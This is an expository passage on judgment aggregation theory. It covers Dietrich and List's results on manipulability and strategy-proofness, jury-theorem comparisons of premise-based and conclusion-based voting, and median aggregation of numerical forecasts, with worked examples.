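A rule is manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group's answer on some proposition can change that answer by submitting a false ballot. Dietrich and List (2007) proved that if members may submit any consistent set, a rule is non-manipulable exactly when it satisfies independence and monotonicity.

To sketch the proof, suppose a rule satisfies independence and monotonicity, and the group accepts p while one member rejects it. By independence, the member can affect the group's answer on p only by changing their own answer on p. That would mean accepting p, and by monotonicity, more support for p won't make the group reject it.

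If a rule violates independence, the group's answer on p differs between two profiles even though each member's answer on p is the same in both. If we turn the first profile into the second by changing one member's ballot at a time, the group's answer on p flips at some step, although the member whose ballot changed has the same view of p as before. The group disagrees with that member either before or after the change, so in one of the two cases the member gains by submitting the other ballot. If a rule satisfies independence but violates monotonicity, some member who opposes p can defeat it by pretending to support it.

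This result concerns opportunities for manipulation. Whether members have an incentive to lie depends on what they want, which can't be inferred from their judgments alone. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming, but wants the group to deny it because a yes would raise the company's taxes. The owner would have a reason to lie even if they were the group's dictator.

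Dietrich and List connect opportunities for manipulation with incentives by assuming that members' preferences are *closeness-respecting*. This means that a member likes one outcome at least as much as another if it agrees with the member's true view wherever the other does. Ranking outcomes by Hamming distance satisfies this condition, but members can also care more about some propositions than others. Under this assumption, non-manipulability is equivalent to *strategy-proofness*, which means that no member can get an outcome they prefer by lying. The assumption is natural for an expert panel whose members want the group to believe the truth as they see it, but less so for people with money at stake.

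The impossibility theorems therefore apply to honest voting too. On a path-connected list of propositions, such as the judges' list with the legal doctrine included, a dictatorship is the only non-manipulable rule that accepts every profile, always returns a complete and consistent set, and can accept or reject each proposition. This is the counterpart for judgments of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a similar result from the 1970s about elections with three or more candidates.

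Conclusion-based voting and supermajority rules are strategy-proof, meaning that no member can gain by lying, but they leave some questions open. Majority voting is both consistent and strategy-proof if the members are aligned and everyone knows that only aligned profiles can occur. The group then adopts the middle member's whole set of answers. This is the only setting in which a group without a dictator can both copy a member's view and have its members vote honestly on each proposition.

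### How to manipulate a copied answer

Representative-voter rules generally violate independence, so they are manipulable. Suppose three members answer six propositions, and the group uses the average-voter rule, which copies the ballot with the fewest total disagreements. Writing each ballot as a string of digits, the members' true views are:

| | True view | Total disagreements | Total if member 3 reports 000000 |
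|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 100000 | 7 | 4 |
| Member 2 | 011000 | 8 | 5 |
| Member 3 | 000111 | 9 | 3 |

If everybody is honest, the group adopts member 1's ballot, 100000, which differs from member 3's view on four propositions. If member 3 reports 000000 instead, that ballot has the smallest total, so the group adopts it. It differs from member 3's true view on only three. Member 3 benefits from the lie however they weigh the propositions, because the two outcomes differ only on the first one, which member 3 rejects. The same lie works under the majority-voter rule.

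In this case the lie helps the group somewhat. The set 000000 is the majority outcome for the true views and has 6 total disagreements with them, against 7 for the honest result. Member 2 gains as well as member 3. Nobody sincerely holds that set, so under a representative-voter rule it can win only if somebody submits it insincerely. The lie is also risky for member 3. If member 1 had voted 000111, member 3 would have got exactly what they wanted by voting honestly, but reporting 000000 would have made the group adopt that set, which differs from member 3's true view on three propositions.

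When the group copies the most common ballot, members can use a different tactic. In the museum vote with member 3 as the tie-breaking chair, member 2 can get the museum funded by submitting the same ballot as member 1. Member 2 would lose the metro, so this only makes sense if they care more about the museum.

The distance rule also violates independence when the propositions are linked. In the earlier example of seven judges, three hold (1,1,1), two hold (1,0,0) and two hold (0,1,0), and the verdict under the rule is liable. The two judges who think there was a contract but no breach want the opposite verdict. If one of them falsely denies the contract, liable and not liable tie. If both do, the verdict is not liable.

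Premise-based voting fails similarly. In the three-judge contract case, it leads to a verdict of liability, which Judge 3, who thinks there was a breach but no contract, can prevent by voting that there was no breach. Dietrich and List show that if judges care only about the verdict, a judge who opposes liability never does worse by rejecting every premise, and one who favors it never does worse by accepting them all. If all the judges vote this way, each premise gets as many votes as liability would have got under conclusion-based voting, so the two methods that Pettit contrasts give the same verdict.

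But premise-based voting is strategy-proof if the judges care only about getting the premises right, since it is then just majority voting on those premises. Judges who know that their findings will set precedents might have this motive. Dietrich and List treat what judges care about as an empirical question that depends on the setting. They conclude, somewhat awkwardly for deliberative democrats, that the method that best suits Pettit's ideal requires members who already care about reasons.

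### What a jury theorem implies about whole sets

Condorcet showed that if jurors judge a yes/no question independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

Suppose three judges must decide two independent premises, and each judge has a 0.7 chance of being right on each one. A single judge gets both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The majority is right on a given premise if all three judges are right (0.343) or exactly two are (0.441), which adds up to 0.784. So majority voting gets both premises right with probability 0.784², or about 0.61. At least one judge gets both right with probability 1 − 0.51³, or about 0.87, but the group can't tell from the ballots which judge it is.

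With two premises and three judges, the majority outcome is always some judge's own set, so the average-voter rule gets 0.61 too. The methods separate when there are three premises:

| Method | Two premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one fixed judge | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Copy the most common set (judge 1's if all differ) | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Average-voter rule | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Majority vote on each premise | 0.61 | 0.48 |
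| At least one judge has everything right | 0.87 | 0.72 |

A group that accepts only a set some member holds loses only about one percentage point here, because most of the time somebody holds the majority outcome. The loss is larger when nobody does. Suppose the judges find (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), and all eight combinations were equally likely beforehand. Each answer is 0.7/0.3 times as likely to be right as wrong. The set (1,1,1) agrees with six of the nine answers and each judge's set agrees with five, so (1,1,1) is the most probable set even though no judge holds it, with a probability of about 0.34 against 0.15 for each judge's set.

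However, the best estimate of the whole set can include a poor estimate of the verdict. If the defendant owes damages only when all three premises are true, these judges are the ones in Nehring's example, and they all oppose damages. The premise-based court orders damages because (1,1,1) is the most likely set. But that set has a probability of only 0.34, so the judges' unanimous verdict is right with probability 0.66. The court should follow the judges if it only wants the right verdict, but (1,1,1) is its best choice if it also has to state its findings on each premise.

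### The right verdict and the right reasons

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz study this difference for a university department voting on tenure, which a candidate deserves only if they are good at both teaching and research. They first compare how often each procedure reaches the correct conclusion for the right reasons. Conclusion-based voting does so when a majority of members are each right about both premises. That majority is then also right about each premise, so premise-based voting does at least as well. With three members who are each right about each premise 70% of the time, the probabilities are 0.61 for premise-based voting and 0.49 for conclusion-based voting.

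The gap can be wide in large groups. If members are right about each premise with probability p, they are right about both with probability p², which is below one half whenever p is below about 0.71. With 101 members and p = 0.7, the majority is almost certain to be right on each premise. But if the candidate deserves tenure, each member votes for it with a probability of only 0.49, and a majority does so only about 42% of the time. Adding members would lower that percentage.

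The ranking can reverse if a correct conclusion is all that matters. A candidate who is good at teaching and bad at research gets the right result even from members who think the reverse. Conclusion-based voting benefits more from such mistakes. For three members with p = 0.7, Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas give these probabilities of a correct decision:

| Chance that a candidate meets each standard | Premise-based voting | Conclusion-based voting |
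|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Conclusion-based voting does better when few candidates meet the standards, mainly because its members reject candidates more often. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that premise-based voting is usually more reliable, but that conclusion-based voting can do better when the group is small, its members aren't very competent and the premises are unlikely to be true. This corrects an earlier conjecture by Pettit and Rabinowicz, who suggested in an appendix that conclusion-based voting was generally better if the reasons didn't matter. Dietrich and List cite List's 2005 and 2006 papers, among others, for the argument that premise-based voting is more accurate. According to *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, de Clippel and Eliaz, who let members differ in accuracy, also found premise-based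 voting better most of the time.

Hartmann and Sprenger explain when a group's reasons matter as well as its decision. A council that rejects a new harbor because it wrongly expects the harbor to lose money may do no harm if the real problem is damage to a marine reserve. But a job applicant turned down for a false reason can contest the decision, even if the applicant was unsuitable, and a court that gives a false reason risks having its judgment overturned.

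They then proved that if members are independent, equally competent and right more than half the time, no *unbiased* rule is more likely than premise-based voting to get the whole set of answers right. A rule is unbiased if reversing every member's answer to a premise reverses the group's answer to that premise and leaves its answers to the other premises unchanged. The rule that copies the most common set is unbiased, so the result applies to it too.

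The proof starts from the fact that an unbiased rule is equally reliable whichever premises are true, so its reliability doesn't depend on how likely each combination of true and false premises was beforehand. We can therefore treat all combinations as equally likely, and then the best estimate is the one that makes the ballots most probable. If members are independent and right more often than not, that estimate is the majority answer on each premise.

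Hartmann and Sprenger also argue that Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the methods unfairly. *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006) tests a version of conclusion-based voting that adopts a whole set of judgments only if more than half the members hold it, and it counts every case without such a majority as an error. Hartmann and Sprenger instead test a version that adopts the most common set, which always gives an answer, and find that it is often only marginally less reliable than premise-based voting. They think a group that needs broad support for its whole position could reasonably accept the lower reliability.

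These results rest on assumptions, such as equal competence, that limit how much a real committee can take from them. If one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, majority voting gets two premises right with probability 0.63, while the best judge does so with probability 0.81. A group that knows who the expert is should copy the expert instead of voting, but it can't identify the expert from the ballots alone.

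Another assumption is that members are equally reliable whether a premise is true or false. Hartmann and Sprenger credit List with observing that someone with a high overall success rate can still be bad at tracking the truth. For example, a judge who always says yes is right 80% of the time if 80% of the premises are true, but their votes give no information about which premises are true.

### The most frequent answer as an estimate

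The case for copying the most common set is stronger when the group is very large and nobody knows what kind of mistakes its members make. *Modal Ranking* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2014) considers many people who each submit a noisy ranking of the same options, as in crowdsourcing. It shows that the most frequent ranking is correct under any "reasonable" type of noise, and that no other rule in a large family has this property.

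With enough votes, the share of people who submit each ranking comes close to the probability that a person submits it. The most frequent ranking is therefore correct as long as people are more likely to submit the true ranking than any other, even if most people get it wrong. The same applies to judgment sets. Suppose the true set is (1,1,1), which 40% of members hold, while 20% each hold (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). The most common set is correct, but majority voting on each proposition gives (1,1,0), because only 40% accept the third.

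According to *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021), Young showed that the maximum-likelihood principle, correctly applied, supports the distance rule, because the best estimate of the true ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements with the voters. This result relies on a particular model of how voters make mistakes. Caragiannis and colleagues make much weaker assumptions but need many more votes. If a panel of 20 people ranks ten options, they might submit 20 different rankings, and the most common one would then depend on the tie-break. In the calculation above, the most common set was also the less accurate choice for three judges.

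### Numbers: manipulation and truth

In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List ask the same questions about numerical judgments. An expert can manipulate an average by exaggerating. The three experts on the economic panel estimated employment at 25, 39 and 26 million, for an average of 30 million. If expert 1 reported 10 million instead of 25, the average would be 25 million, which is expert 1's true estimate. The median is 26 million, and it would stay there however low an estimate expert 1 reported.

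Dietrich and List prove that non-manipulability requires independence and reinforcement monotonicity, the two conditions that seemed most open to question in their impossibility theorem. When the judgments are numbers, the full requirements are slightly stricter. The group's value must stay the same when a member's value moves closer to it, and a member who agrees with the group must not be able to shift its value by more than they shift their own. The proposition-wise median satisfies both. Together, the two theorems imply that, for any non-simple problem, no non-manipulable rule can meet the impossibility theorem's other four conditions. Dietrich and List add that members may not manipulate even when they could, since they may not know how the others will vote or may prefer to be honest.

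A 1907 report by the statistician Francis Galton shows how close a group's answer can come to the truth. About 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox at an agricultural fair. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.75% above the true weight of 1,198, while the average individual error was far greater. A few absurd guesses of zero or a million pounds wouldn't have affected the median.

Their first theorem on truth extends Condorcet's jury theorem to many propositions and many possible values. A member is competent on a proposition if they have a better than even chance of not overestimating its true value and a better than even chance of not underestimating it. If members are independent, equally reliable and competent on every proposition, the proposition-wise median becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its chance of being exactly right on each proposition approaches 1. Since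 the true values are consistent with one another, the chance that the median is inconsistent approaches 0.

This would leave no reason to use any other method in a large group, but the competence condition is harder to meet than it looks. The two chances can both exceed one half only if members have some chance of being exactly right, so the theorem suits weights rounded to the nearest pound better than weights measured with unlimited precision. Competence on the premises also doesn't guarantee competence on the conclusion. Judges who are right 70% of the time on the contract and on the breach find a liable defendant liable only 49% of the time. When the defendant is liable, a large court that votes on all three propositions will therefore contradict itself more often than not.

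Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions very unrealistic for another reason, which is that members who share evidence or talk to one another can all be misled in the same way. Their second theorem includes such common influences in the description of the situation and assumes only that members *tend* to be competent, meaning that situations in which they do well are at least as likely as those in which they do equally badly. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy usually stays below a limit that is less than 1, because extra members don't help when the evidence misleads everybody.

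They conclude that the median performs "reasonably well" overall. It can't be manipulated and tends to improve as the group grows, but its results can be inconsistent. One remedy is to take medians only of the premises and calculate the rest from them. For the economic panel, this gives expert 3's forecast, with a GDP of 2,756 billion euros.

This protects only the premises from manipulation. Expert 1 predicted a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, and could make the panel forecast exactly that figure by reporting employment of about 27.4 million instead of 25 million. The result also depends on which variables the panel treats as premises. If the panel took the medians of productivity and GDP and calculated employment from them, it would forecast 27.4 million workers instead of 26 million, even though no expert had changed an estimate. Dietrich and List think this dependence is harmless when it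 is clear which variables determine the others, but that may not be clear in an economy or a climate system.
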